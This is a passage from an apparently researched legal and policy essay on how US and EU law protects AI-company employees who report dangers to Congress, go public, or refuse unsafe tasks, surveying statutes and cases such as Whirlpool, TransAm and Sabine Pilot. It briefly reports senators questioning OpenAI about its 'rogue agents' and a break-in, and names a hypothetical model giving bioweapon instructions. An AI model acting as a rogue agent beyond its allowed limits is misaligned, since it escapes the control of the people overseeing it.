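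Neither text mentions staff, although an aide will usually be the first person to read a worker's letter. New York's section 740 covers any "member or employee" of Congress, and the federal law on contractors' employees names "a representative of a committee". An employer could argue that Congress left staff out of the AWPA on purpose. A court would probably reject this, because members and committees do most of their work through staff. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court treated a senator's aide as the senator's alter ego when the aide helped with legislative work. A worker can reduce the risk by addressing her report to the member or committee by name, even if she hands it to an aide.

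SB 53 is less clear about Congress, because it protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk to "a federal authority" but does not define that term. Congress is federal and has authority to investigate, which supports including it. But "authority" often means an executive body that enforces rules, and section 1102.5 separately mentions testimony before "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry", wording the California legislature did not use in SB 53. An employee whose concern involves a violation of law can rely on section 1102.5. If her concern does not involve a violation, she would be wise to send the same report to California's Attorney General before she contacts Congress.

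The AWPA does not cover state or local legislatures, which have also begun to question AI companies. On 5 October 2026, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testified to the New York City Council. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined remotely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council's speaker warned that she could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The AWPA would not protect a current employee who gave the council evidence of a dangerous model. In New York, Section 740 would help her more because it covers elected local bodies, though she might first have to tell her supervisor.

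### Insiders who have gone to the Senate

In September 2024, four former insiders from OpenAI, Google and Meta testified about AI to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This is almost exactly what the AWPA calls an "AI security vulnerability", so the bill would protect a current employee who told a committee the same thing. The bill might not cover someone in the position of another witness, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, because it protects employees and contractors, and an outside director may be neither.

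All four witnesses had already left the companies they criticised, but Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge were still researchers at Meta when they went to Congress anonymously in May 2025. They and four former colleagues alleged that Meta had suppressed research into dangers to children from its virtual-reality headsets and social media. Meta dismissed DeFriez in January 2026 and Sevedge in May. In a letter that Grassley published, their lawyers allege that Meta dismissed them because of their disclosures. The lawyers say that each man was the only person on his team to lose his job and that both had excellent performance reviews. Meta told DeFriez that a reorganisation had eliminated his role.

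The lawyers also describe how Meta could have identified the two men. The Senate committee published their declarations without their names, but with details of their roles and of the concerns they had raised at work. Meta kept records of who opened which files, and at least one document they gave the committee carried a watermark unique to the employee who had opened it. These are one side's allegations, but other workers who give documents to Congress could be identified in similar ways. No statute requires a congressional office to keep a private-sector worker's identity secret, so a worker should agree with the office on what it may publish before handing anything over.

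Grassley asked Meta whether it has ever dismissed anyone for disclosing information to Congress, among other questions listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026). Even if the AWPA had been law, it might not have protected the two researchers, because their complaint was mainly about children's safety, not AI. Their lawyers say managers told the two to avoid research that could expose Meta to liability under children's privacy law, so a state statute that covers reports of violations may suit them better.

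Contracts can also discourage testimony. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, testified against Meta in April 2025, a few weeks after an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting her critical memoir. Senator Grassley questioned whether her severance agreement broke securities regulations in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley to Zuckerberg*. A witness in her position can ask the committee for a subpoena, since a private confidentiality agreement does not excuse anyone from obeying one. Threatening a witness to prevent testimony to Congress can be a federal crime. But the crime of retaliating against someone's livelihood covers only reports to law enforcement, so an employer who fires the witness after the hearing may not commit it.

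### Trade secrets and classified material

A member of Congress probably counts as a federal official under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, but the act gives a worker immunity only if she discloses the secret "in confidence". That condition is harder to meet with Congress than with a regulator. If she gives a senator a secret training method expecting him to read it out at a hearing, her former employer could argue that she did not disclose it in confidence. She can avoid the problem by letting the committee demand the technical documents from the company.

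The rules for classified information are stricter, and they matter to AI workers whose employers have contracts with defence or intelligence agencies. The AWPA protects only a "lawful act", so it would not protect an unauthorised disclosure, even to a senator. Contractors to intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees under a 1998 law, but they must start with an inspector general and follow instructions on how to contact the committees securely. A worker who is unsure whether her information is classified should see a lawyer with a security clearance before she writes to anyone.

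### Talking to journalists and outside researchers

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private employers, so it does not stop a company from firing an employee for talking to the press. The AWPA probably would not protect her either, because its list of protected recipients has the same structure as the one in Sarbanes-Oxley. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for giving information to a Seattle newspaper, holding that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports only to the recipients it lists. The auditors argued that their disclosures were covered because a newspaper story could cause information to reach Congress, but the court disagreed. The engineer could, however, give her evidence to a congressional committee, which could then publish it.

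Other laws protect some public speech, but they cover warnings about AI safety poorly. Federal labour law lets most employees who are not supervisors speak together in public about their working conditions. In *NLRB v. Electrical Workers* (1953), however, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. An engineer who calls a model dangerous to the public is also criticising the employer's product, and so might not be protected. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. That might protect a post urging Congress to pass a bill, but probably not one revealing that a model failed a test.

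Outside safety researchers are not on the AWPA's list either. By early October 2026, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at a non-profit. Its security team examined their phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information and not for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

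Balesni said he had OpenAI's permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. The proposal asked AI companies not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read. Korbak's job included working with METR, the non-profit that was investigating the Hugging Face break-in and had contracted Greenblatt to help. In a post quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR.

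The AWPA would probably not have protected these conversations, whichever account is true, because neither Greenblatt nor METR is a listed recipient. Balesni also raised the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, which might qualify as an internal report, but he would have to link his dismissal to that report rather than to his messages with Greenblatt. Korbak said that colleagues had since become afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has asked companies to adopt a clear written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, which would help both sides.

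### The public warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he had first raised his concerns with his bosses.

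Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed the next day. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* adds that Hubinger considered the risk from current models relatively low. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, also supported Coxon's warning in a personal capacity. There is no report that Anthropic retaliated against any of them.

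Coxon gave up stock by leaving Anthropic after four months, since employees' shares begin to vest after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what competition would make companies do later. The AWPA would probably not have protected his warning even if he had sent it privately to a senator, because he was not reporting a violation or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Hubinger's remark about the lack of a plan comes closer to qualifying, but it concerned systems that do not yet exist, and courts tend to reject speculative dangers, so whistleblower law would have offered him little help if Anthropic had punished him.

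Several employees at OpenAI also spoke out that month. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that it let him say so. OpenAI fired him within weeks. Neither he nor OpenAI has said that the post was the reason, and the timing does not show that it was. But an employer's tolerance alone gives a worker no legal claim if the employer later punishes her for speaking out.

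Coxon's warning drew a quick response from Congress. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports calls for new rules from Democrats and a smaller number of Republicans. Senator Ted Cruz said he was working on a bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal each wrote to OpenAI to ask about its rogue agents. Coxon's posts were not the only cause, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July and had already received similar letters. Still, Congress paid attention to a warning that few agencies could have acted on, because it identified no broken law. That attention has not yet led to protection, since Grassley's attempt to pass the AWPA by unanimous consent failed later that month.

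### When does the law protect going public?

Under Article 15 of the EU directive, public disclosure is mainly a last resort. To be protected, the worker must meet the directive's usual requirements and one of the conditions in the table. Gitau and colleagues proposed a similar amendment to the AWPA in July 2026.

| Reason for going public | Article 15 | Proposed AWPA amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier report failed | An authority took no appropriate action by its deadline, usually three months | A report inside or outside the company led to no adequate action within a reasonable period |
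| Urgent danger | An imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage | An imminent and serious danger to public safety or health |
| Other channels will not work | A report to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success | An internal or external report would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or hidden evidence |

Suppose the engineer worked in Paris and her manager had ordered the release for tomorrow morning. If she reasonably believed that the model would give users working instructions for a biological weapon, and that releasing it would breach the AI Act, she could go to a newspaper tonight. If the danger were slow to develop, she would normally have to report to an authority first and wait for its answer.

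European human rights law can go further. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an accounting firm's employee who had given a journalist documents about multinationals' tax arrangements. Luxembourg's courts had fined him €1,000, although the information was of public interest. The arrangements were legal, so the case suggests that the law can sometimes protect a worker whose public disclosure reveals no breach. But courts weigh the public interest against the harm to the employer only after the disclosure, so a worker cannot be sure beforehand that she will be protected.

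Federal employees already have some protection for direct public disclosure, so Gitau and colleagues overstate when they call it unprecedented in the United States. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not limit whom federal employees may tell, unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for a federal air marshal who had told a reporter that the government planned to remove marshals from some long flights. A comparable right for employees of private AI companies would still be a large change.

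The proposed amendment is also looser than Article 15. A failed complaint to a manager could be enough to protect a worker who then went public, even if she had never contacted the government. The futility condition could be even looser, because a worker who knows how little American agencies can do about a dangerous but lawful model could reasonably expect almost any report to be futile and go straight to the press. Congress could prevent this by requiring workers to report to an agency or a congressional committee first, except in an emergency.

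### Leaks, trade secrets and mistaken alarms

A public warning can do harm that a confidential one cannot. If the engineer publishes the prompts that made a model design a pathogen, the company can fix the model, but nobody can make readers forget the prompts. The proposed amendment excludes classified information, but many dangerous details about AI are not classified, such as a working attack on a company's safeguards. A better rule would protect only what a worker reasonably needs to reveal to make the danger clear. The EU directive has a similar test of necessity, and the Right to Warn letter accepted limits on disclosing trade secrets. Coxon and Hubinger drew a great deal of attention without publishing any technical instructions.

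Companies also have a commercial reason to object. Even Anthropic, which gives METR's staff access similar to an employee's, tells its employees not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. If a company cannot trust its researchers to keep such secrets, it may let fewer of them see the evidence of danger. The proposed amendment would forbid retaliation but would not extend trade-secret immunity to disclosures to the press, so a worker could keep her job and still be sued. Congress could extend the immunity to secrets that she needs to reveal in an emergency, and still let companies sue if she reveals others.

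Mistakes are harder to guard against. In the earlier example of faulty testing software, a colleague found the problem within a week. If the engineer had gone to a newspaper on the first day, the company would have had to persuade the public that its model was safe, and sceptics might have dismissed the next warning. Requiring workers to report through official channels first gives someone time to find such errors, but the exception for imminent danger removes that time when the pressure to speak is greatest. Gitau and colleagues argue that without any protection for going public, a worker must stay within official channels even after those channels fail, or lose all protection. An emergency exception seems worth the risk of some false alarms, provided that a worker who could have checked her evidence in an hour has to show why she didn't.

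## When does existing law let a worker refuse a task?

American law gives workers no general right to refuse an unsafe or unlawful task. They have to rely on separate statutes and court decisions, each of which protects refusals only on certain grounds: danger to the worker, danger to the public, or a breach of the law. State law will help most employees of AI companies more than federal law. California protects a refusal only if the task would actually have broken a law. New York also protects a refusal if the worker reasonably believes that the employer's activity seriously endangers the public, even if the activity is legal.

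The table compares the conditions. OSHA is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the Labor Department agency that investigates complaints under more than twenty whistleblower laws.

| Law | Accepted reason | Belief required | Must she raise it first? | Must the task really be illegal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Death or serious injury to the worker | Reasonable, in good faith | Where possible | No |
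| Trucking law (danger) | Serious injury to the driver or the public | Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Trucking law (illegality) | Breach of a federal vehicle rule | Belief is not enough | Yes, according to OSHA | Yes |
| Nuclear law | Breach of nuclear law | Reasonable, according to OSHA | Yes | No, according to OSHA |
| Consumer product law | Breach of product safety law | Reasonable | No | No |
| Law for federal employees | Order to break a law, rule or regulation | Belief is probably not enough | No | Probably |
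| California Labor Code 1102.5(c) | Breach of a law or regulation | Belief is not enough | No | Yes |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Breach of law, or danger to the public | Reasonable | No | No |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Breach of state or federal law | Good faith | No | No |
| Texas, *Sabine Pilot* | A crime | Belief is probably not enough | No | Probably |
| National Labor Relations Act, section 7 | Working conditions, if workers act together | Need not be reasonable | No | No |
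| National Labor Relations Act, section 502 | Abnormal danger at the workplace | Good faith, with objective evidence | No | No |

### Danger to the worker

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbids employers to punish a worker for exercising "any right afforded by this Act", but it does not mention a right to refuse. The Labor Department added one by regulation, in 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2). Whirlpool challenged the regulation, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980).

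Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell were maintenance workers at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Marion, Ohio. Part of their job was to clear a wire-mesh screen, about 20 feet above the floor, that caught objects falling from overhead conveyors. Several workers had fallen partly through the old mesh, and on 28 June 1974 a man fell through it and died. The company then banned maintenance staff from stepping on the screen or its frame. Deemer and Cornwell still thought the screen was unsafe and complained to two managers. The second, the plant's safety director, told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing, but gave them the OSHA contact details they had asked for. Deemer called OSHA that day. The following night, their foreman ordered them to do their usual work on a section of old screen, apparently against the company's own ban. They refused. The company sent them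 home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

The regulation starts from the position that workers generally may not walk off the job over a hazard, because the employer will usually fix it or OSHA can inspect. It makes an exception for emergencies. Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, a memorandum to OSHA's investigators, breaks the exception into five conditions:

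- the worker reasonably fears death or serious injury;
- she refuses in good faith;
- she has no reasonable alternative, such as a safer way to do the same task;
- there is too little time to remove the danger through the normal enforcement process;
- where possible, she has asked the employer to correct the danger and the employer has not done so.

The employer need not have broken any safety rule. Whirlpool objected that when Congress passed the act, it had rejected both a right to strike over safety with full pay and a power for officials to shut down a dangerous plant. The Court answered that the regulation created neither, because it does not require employers to pay workers who refuse or let those workers order the employer to fix anything. It only lets them avoid danger without being punished for it.

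OSHA's own staff have had trouble applying the fourth condition. Garrahan found that they had dismissed complaints simply because the worker had not called the agency. One man refused to drive a forklift, saying he had never been trained, and his employer fired him about ten minutes later. The memorandum directed investigators to ask whether a worker in his position had time to call. About 22% of the cases discussed in OSHA's internal review meetings in fiscal year 2014 involved a possible misapplication of the refusal rule.

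Garrahan also warned investigators to examine any complaints the worker made before refusing. A worker usually complains before she refuses, and the complaint can qualify for protection even if the refusal fails one of the five conditions. One labourer had reported that poor protective equipment had left both his hands infected. His later refusal was probably unprotected, but the agency should have investigated whether the employer had dismissed him for his complaints, which were protected.

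The regulation is of little use to someone who fears for other people, such as an engineer who ships a dangerous product from her desk and is in no physical danger herself. It covers a worker who refuses to "expose himself to the dangerous condition", and FindLaw's *Exercise of any right afforded by the Act* shows that the wording was still the same in January 2025.

### Danger to the public

Truck drivers have a broader right to refuse than factory workers. Under 49 U.S.C. 31105, as reproduced in OSHA's *Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)*, an employer may not punish an employee who refuses to operate a vehicle because of "a reasonable apprehension of serious injury to the employee or the public". The fear must come from a hazardous condition of the vehicle that a reasonable person in the same circumstances would see as a real danger. The driver must also have tried and failed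 to get the employer to correct the problem, but does not have to show that there was too little time to involve a regulator.

Alphonse Maddin's case tested how far this right extends. The Tenth Circuit's *TransAm Trucking, Inc. v. Administrative Review Board* (2016) describes how, on a January night in 2009, the brakes on Maddin's trailer froze beside an Illinois highway. The cab's heater was not working. Maddin reported the brakes, fell asleep while waiting for a repair truck, and woke about two hours later with a numb torso and no feeling in his feet. A dispatcher told him to "hang in there". Half an hour later, Maddin unhitched the trailer and called his supervisor, who told him to either drag the trailer with its brakes locked or stay with it. Maddin did neither and drove off in the truck to get help. The repair truck arrived within 15 minutes, and he drove back to meet it. TransAm fired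 him less than a week later for abandoning his load.

Maddin had clearly disobeyed his supervisor, but the statute protects an employee who "refuses to operate a vehicle", and he had driven one. Two of the three judges still ruled for him. Congress had not defined "operate", and the Labor Department read it to include ways of controlling a vehicle other than driving, such as staying with it at the roadside. The majority accepted this reading under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. On that reading, Maddin had refused to operate the truck and trailer as his supervisor had ordered, even though he drove the truck away.

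Judge Neil Gorsuch, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, dissented. In his view, TransAm had met the statute's requirement by letting Maddin stay where he was, and had fired him for choosing to drive. Gorsuch compared the majority's reading to saying that an employee who may refuse to use an office computer may also write a novel on it. He suggested that Congress may have found it easier to agree on a right to do nothing than on rules for when workers may do what they think is safe.

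That plausibly explains why a legislature might choose narrow words, but Gorsuch made TransAm's offer sound more acceptable than it was. He called waiting in the truck "legal if unpleasant", although the company did not dispute that Maddin reasonably feared serious injury if he stayed. Fordham Law News' *Neil Gorsuch and the "Frozen Trucker"* accuses him of abusing statutory interpretation. The majority also answered his textual argument with a dictionary that defines "operate" as to "control the functioning of" something, which covers more than driving.

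The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* are still valid precedent, but a court deciding the question for the first time no longer has to defer to the Labor Department's reading of the statute. A worker is therefore legally safer if she only declines an order than if she also carries out a plan of her own.

Two other rules come closer to office work than the one for drivers. OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* explains that railway and public transit employees may refuse to authorise the use of safety equipment, track or structures in a hazardous condition. This protects someone whose task is to approve equipment that other people will use. The worker must reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, with no reasonable alternative and too little time to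 remove the danger. Where possible, she must also tell the employer about the hazard and say that she will not continue unless it is corrected. A seaman may also refuse duties that he reasonably fears would seriously injure the public, if he has first asked the employer to correct the unsafe condition.

### Refusing to break federal law

The trucking statute also protects a driver who refuses because "the operation violates a regulation, standard, or order of the United States" on vehicle safety, health or security. Timothy Bailey refused to drive a vehicle he believed was overweight, and his employer fired him. The Labor Department ruled for Bailey, but the Eleventh Circuit appeals court held in *Koch Foods, LLC v. Secretary, U.S. Dept. of Labor* (2013) that "violates" means an actual violation. It sent the case back for the department to decide whether driving the vehicle would actually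 have broken a rule.

A driver who reasonably but wrongly believes that a truck will crash can refuse to drive it. A reasonable but mistaken belief that the truck exceeds a weight limit doesn't justify a refusal unless the weight also makes the truck seem dangerous. The difference comes entirely from the wording, since only the clause on danger mentions the employee's apprehension. OSHA requires the driver to seek a correction before either kind of refusal.

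Nuclear industry workers have had an express right to refuse illegal work since 1992, when Congress amended the statute that protects them. Under 42 U.S.C. 5851, as reproduced on OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)* page, an employer may not punish an employee who "refused to engage in any practice made unlawful" by the nuclear statutes, "if the employee has identified the alleged illegality to the employer". The clause therefore doesn't cover a worker who stays away from the task without telling the employer what is wrong. Telling the employer gives it a chance to fix the problem or explain why there isn't one.

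The words "made unlawful" could be read as strictly as the trucking law, but "alleged illegality" suggests a looser reading, because an allegation can be mistaken. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA) Whistleblower Protection Provision* adopts the looser reading, under which a worker needs only a reasonable belief to refuse. The agency judges that belief by the worker's training and experience, so an expert may have to meet a higher standard than a novice. The desk aid is guidance for investigators and does not bind a court.

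One of its examples shows how a refusal can lose protection. An employee sees dust at a work site in a nuclear plant, learns that the previous shift wore masks there, and asks for one. The employer says no, and the employee refuses to continue. If he honestly and reasonably believes that the dust endangers him, the law protects his refusal. A foreman then tests the air, finds no detectable radioactive contamination and explains the result. If the employee still refuses, he loses protection unless his expertise or other knowledge gives him reasonable grounds to doubt the test. The rule gives employers a reason to investigate, since properly addressing the employee's concern can end his right to refuse.

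The nuclear law also covers some refusals that do not concern a specific violation. A catch-all clause protects action "to carry out the purposes" of the nuclear statutes. OSHA interprets this to include refusals over safety hazards, provided the worker describes the hazard clearly enough for the employer to address it. A janitor who says only that an area "just isn't safe" has probably not described the hazard clearly enough. Refusing to sign an inspection report can also be protected if the employee reasonably believes that signing it would break the rules or compromise public safety.

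The consumer product law of 2008 is the easiest for workers to use. OSHA's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)* gives the text of 15 U.S.C. 2087, which protects an employee who "objected to, or refused to participate in, any activity, policy, practice, or assigned task" that she reasonably believed violated a law or rule that the Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces. Suppose a warehouse worker refuses to ship toys because a supplier's report shows too much lead in the paint, and a second laboratory later finds that the report was wrong. The law still protects her if her belief was reasonable. It does not require her to raise the matter before refusing, but if she told nobody, she would find it hard to prove why she refused.

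The words "assigned task" matter because an employer could otherwise argue that a single instruction was not a "policy" or a "practice". The law protects a refusal only if the worker reasonably believes that the task breaks one of the commission's rules or statutes; the product being dangerous is not enough. The law binds only manufacturers, private labellers, distributors and retailers. Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers, notes that the law probably does not cover a product that is not customarily made or distributed for consumers.

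Neither the nuclear law nor the consumer product law protects an employee who deliberately causes a violation without direction from the employer.

### Federal employees

U.S. law (5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D)) forbids federal managers to punish a civil servant for disobeying an order that "would require the individual to violate a law, rule, or regulation". The House committee report on the *Follow the Rules Act* describes the original 1989 provision as an explicit rejection of the policy that federal employees should "obey first, grieve later".

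The clause used to cover only orders to violate "a law". In *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016), the Federal Circuit ruled against an employee who had refused an order that he said would breach a regulation. It relied on the Supreme Court's recent holding, in the air marshal's case, that "law" in a neighbouring clause meant only a statute. Congress added "rule, or regulation" the next year. Brookings' *The third option for federal employees faced with illegal orders* (2025) reports that the vote was unanimous.

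An employee who refuses an order in the mistaken belief that it is illegal is probably still at risk. The same section protects disclosures that an employee "reasonably believes" show wrongdoing, but the clause on refusal omits those words and covers an order that "would require" a violation. Courts have also been unsympathetic to employees who refuse before finding out what an order involves. In *Pedeleose v. Department of Defense*, a man refused to cooperate with an internal investigation that he considered illegal. The court noted that he had not let the investigator ask any substantive questions, and concluded that he had only an "unsupported subjective belief".

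Brookings adds that many federal employees, and some of the lawyers who represent them, do not know about the right, and that reinstatement can take months. It is also easy to misjudge who is covered. Brookings praises the example of Brian Driscoll, who as acting head of the FBI refused to fire agents for investigating the January 6 rioters, but the section's definition of an agency excludes the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency.

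### What the states protect

California's general whistleblower statute treats refusing and reporting differently. Under section 1102.5(b), a worker who reports needs only reasonable cause to believe there is a violation. Section 1102.5(c) protects an employee who refuses to take part in something that "would result in a violation" of a statute, rule or regulation, and does not mention belief. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a state appeals court held that the employee must therefore show that the activity would actually have broken a specific law. The judge decides whether it would have. The employee does not have to raise the concern before refusing.

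A California worker can also sue for damages under the public policy exception to employment at will. In the leading case, *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1980), an employee said his oil company had fired him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. This claim may give more protection to a worker who wrongly believes a task is illegal. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998), an inspector had complained that his employer was shipping aircraft parts that had failed inspection, and the state's Supreme Court required only a reasonable suspicion of illegality. But Green had reported a problem, not refused a task, so the case does not settle what an employee who refuses must prove.

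Section 740 of New York's Labor Law goes further, protecting a worker who "objects to, or refuses to participate in any such activity, policy or practice". "Such" refers to an activity of the employer that the worker reasonably believes violates the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so a refusal can qualify even if the activity is legal. The duty to try to notify the employer applies only to reports to a public body, so a worker can refuse without complaining first. New York required an actual violation until an amendment took effect in January 2022, and courts have had little time since then to decide how much danger justifies a refusal.

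Illinois amended its Whistleblower Act effective 1 January 2025. The old section 20 protected a refusal only if the activity would actually break the law. An employee now needs only a "good faith belief" that taking part would violate a state or federal law, rule or regulation, which appears to be more forgiving than a reasonable-belief standard. The amendment also protects employees who disclose a public danger, but it does not protect refusals on that ground. An employee who tells her supervisor that a lawful product is dangerous may therefore have no protection under the act if she then declines to work on it.

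An Illinois worker must also make her refusal clear. In *Sardiga v. Northern Trust Co.* (2011), an appeals court held that complaining or questioning does not count as "refusing". An employee who argues against an order and then carries it out has at most made a report.

Texas has the narrowest of these rules. Michael Hauck, a deckhand, saw a sign on his boat that said it was illegal to pump the bilges into the water. He called the Coast Guard, which confirmed this, and he refused to do it. He said his employer fired him for refusing, while the employer blamed other failings in his work. In *Sabine Pilot Service, Inc. v. Hauck* (1985), the Texas Supreme Court created an exception to employment at will for a worker dismissed for "the sole reason that the employee refused to perform an illegal act". The act must carry a criminal penalty, and later decisions have generally not protected workers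 who mistakenly believed that it did. Because refusal must be the only reason for the dismissal, an employer can win by showing that it had another genuine reason.

Hauck's rule still gives workers more protection than Texas gives them for speaking up. In *Austin v. HealthTrust* (1998), the same court declined to create a similar exception for private employees who report wrongdoing. A Texas worker fired for refusing her manager's order to commit a crime may have a claim, but she has none under the common law if she is fired only for reporting him.

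### Refusing together

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to act as a group, or engage in "concerted activities", for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962), seven machinists in Baltimore walked out of a bitterly cold workshop after the furnace broke down, and the company fired them. The Supreme Court ruled for the machinists. Their protection did not depend on whether walking out was reasonable, whether they had first made a specific demand, or whether the company had broken a safety rule.

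A worker who refuses a task alone can sometimes count as acting with a group. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), a driver refused to drive a rubbish truck because he believed its brakes were faulty. His union's contract gave drivers a right to refuse unsafe vehicles, and the Supreme Court held that he was acting in concert with his colleagues if he honestly and reasonably invoked that right. A worker without such a contract usually needs to act with others or on their behalf.

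For AI workers, the subject of the dispute matters more than the number of people involved. Section 7 protects people in their role as employees, so it may not cover a refusal based only on danger to customers or the public. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), two nursing-home employees called a state hotline about excessive heat. The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that applies the act, found the call unprotected because they had made it out of concern for the residents and not over their own working conditions. A group that refuses to take part in a launch would have a stronger case if it could honestly connect the refusal to its own hours, safety or legal exposure.

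The board also distinguishes between stopping work and choosing which work to do. Employees who stay on the job, accept their pay and refuse only part of their duties may be engaged in a "partial strike", which the act generally does not protect. An engineer who refuses one task but keeps doing the rest of her job may therefore be unprotected. If she and her colleagues stop work entirely, the employer normally may not fire them for it, but it may hire permanent replacements if the strike is over economic demands.

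Section 502 of the same body of law is meant for physical danger, and does not treat it as a strike when employees stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions for work at the place of employment". This mainly benefits workers whose union has promised not to strike. Employees need more than an honest fear, because in *Gateway Coal Co. v. United Mine Workers* (1974) the Supreme Court required "ascertainable, objective evidence" of the danger. Section 502 covers a single employee as well as a group, but it does not cover danger to people elsewhere.

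Neither section protects supervisors or independent contractors. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgment to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or who effectively recommends such decisions. A job title does not decide whether someone is a supervisor. A "lead" researcher who only gives technical advice is probably an employee, while one who assigns people to projects and answers for their performance may well be a supervisor. Courts also exclude managers who make company policy. The act therefore does not protect many of the senior people whose refusal would be most likely to delay a release.

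### Which of these can an AI developer's employee use today?

Whether the federal laws protect a worker who refuses a task depends on her job and the product. A technician told to repair live electrical equipment in a data centre can use the workplace safety rule. A safety driver in a self-driving truck can use the trucking law if the vehicle seems dangerous. The nuclear law may cover an engineer whose company supplies software to a nuclear plant, because OSHA treats the plant's contractors as covered employers, but only if the task she refuses is connected with nuclear safety. The consumer product law could apply to a company that sells an AI-powered toy, but it is far less clear that a chatbot on a website is a consumer product. Staff at CAISI, the government's testing centre, can use the clause for federal employees if an order would require them to break a rule.

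Most people who build or test AI models do none of these jobs, and neither SB 53 nor the proposed AWPA has a refusal clause. Non-supervisory staff can still refuse together under section 7 when the dispute is about their own working conditions. Workers who refuse because of what a model might do to other people have to rely on state law.

In California, section 1102.5(c) protects an employee who refuses to take part in a release that would violate SB 53, for example because a large developer's own safety framework forbids it. The protection applies only if the release would actually break the law. If the framework allows an exception she didn't know about, her refusal may be unprotected, even if her mistake was reasonable. She can reduce this risk by writing to her manager before she refuses, describing the test result that concerns her and the rule she believes the release would break. That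 message can be a protected report under section 1102.5(b), which requires only reasonable cause to believe there is a violation. Her employer could still argue that it dismissed her because of the refusal rather than the report.

To refuse a task, an employee in Illinois needs only an honest belief that taking part would break the law. In Texas, she must identify a crime, so a breach of California's SB 53, which carries civil penalties, would not qualify. New York offers the best protection for refusing work on a model that is dangerous but legal, if the worker reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific.

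## Should AI workers be protected when they refuse to work on a system judged unsafe?

AI workers need protection when they refuse a task that would break the law. The case for protecting them briefly is also good when a recorded test or a qualified evaluator has found a serious danger, but it is weaker when a worker relies only on her own judgment. No AI bill in Congress appears to protect any of these refusals, though a proposed amendment to the AWPA would protect workers who refuse some illegal tasks.

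### Why protecting reports is not enough

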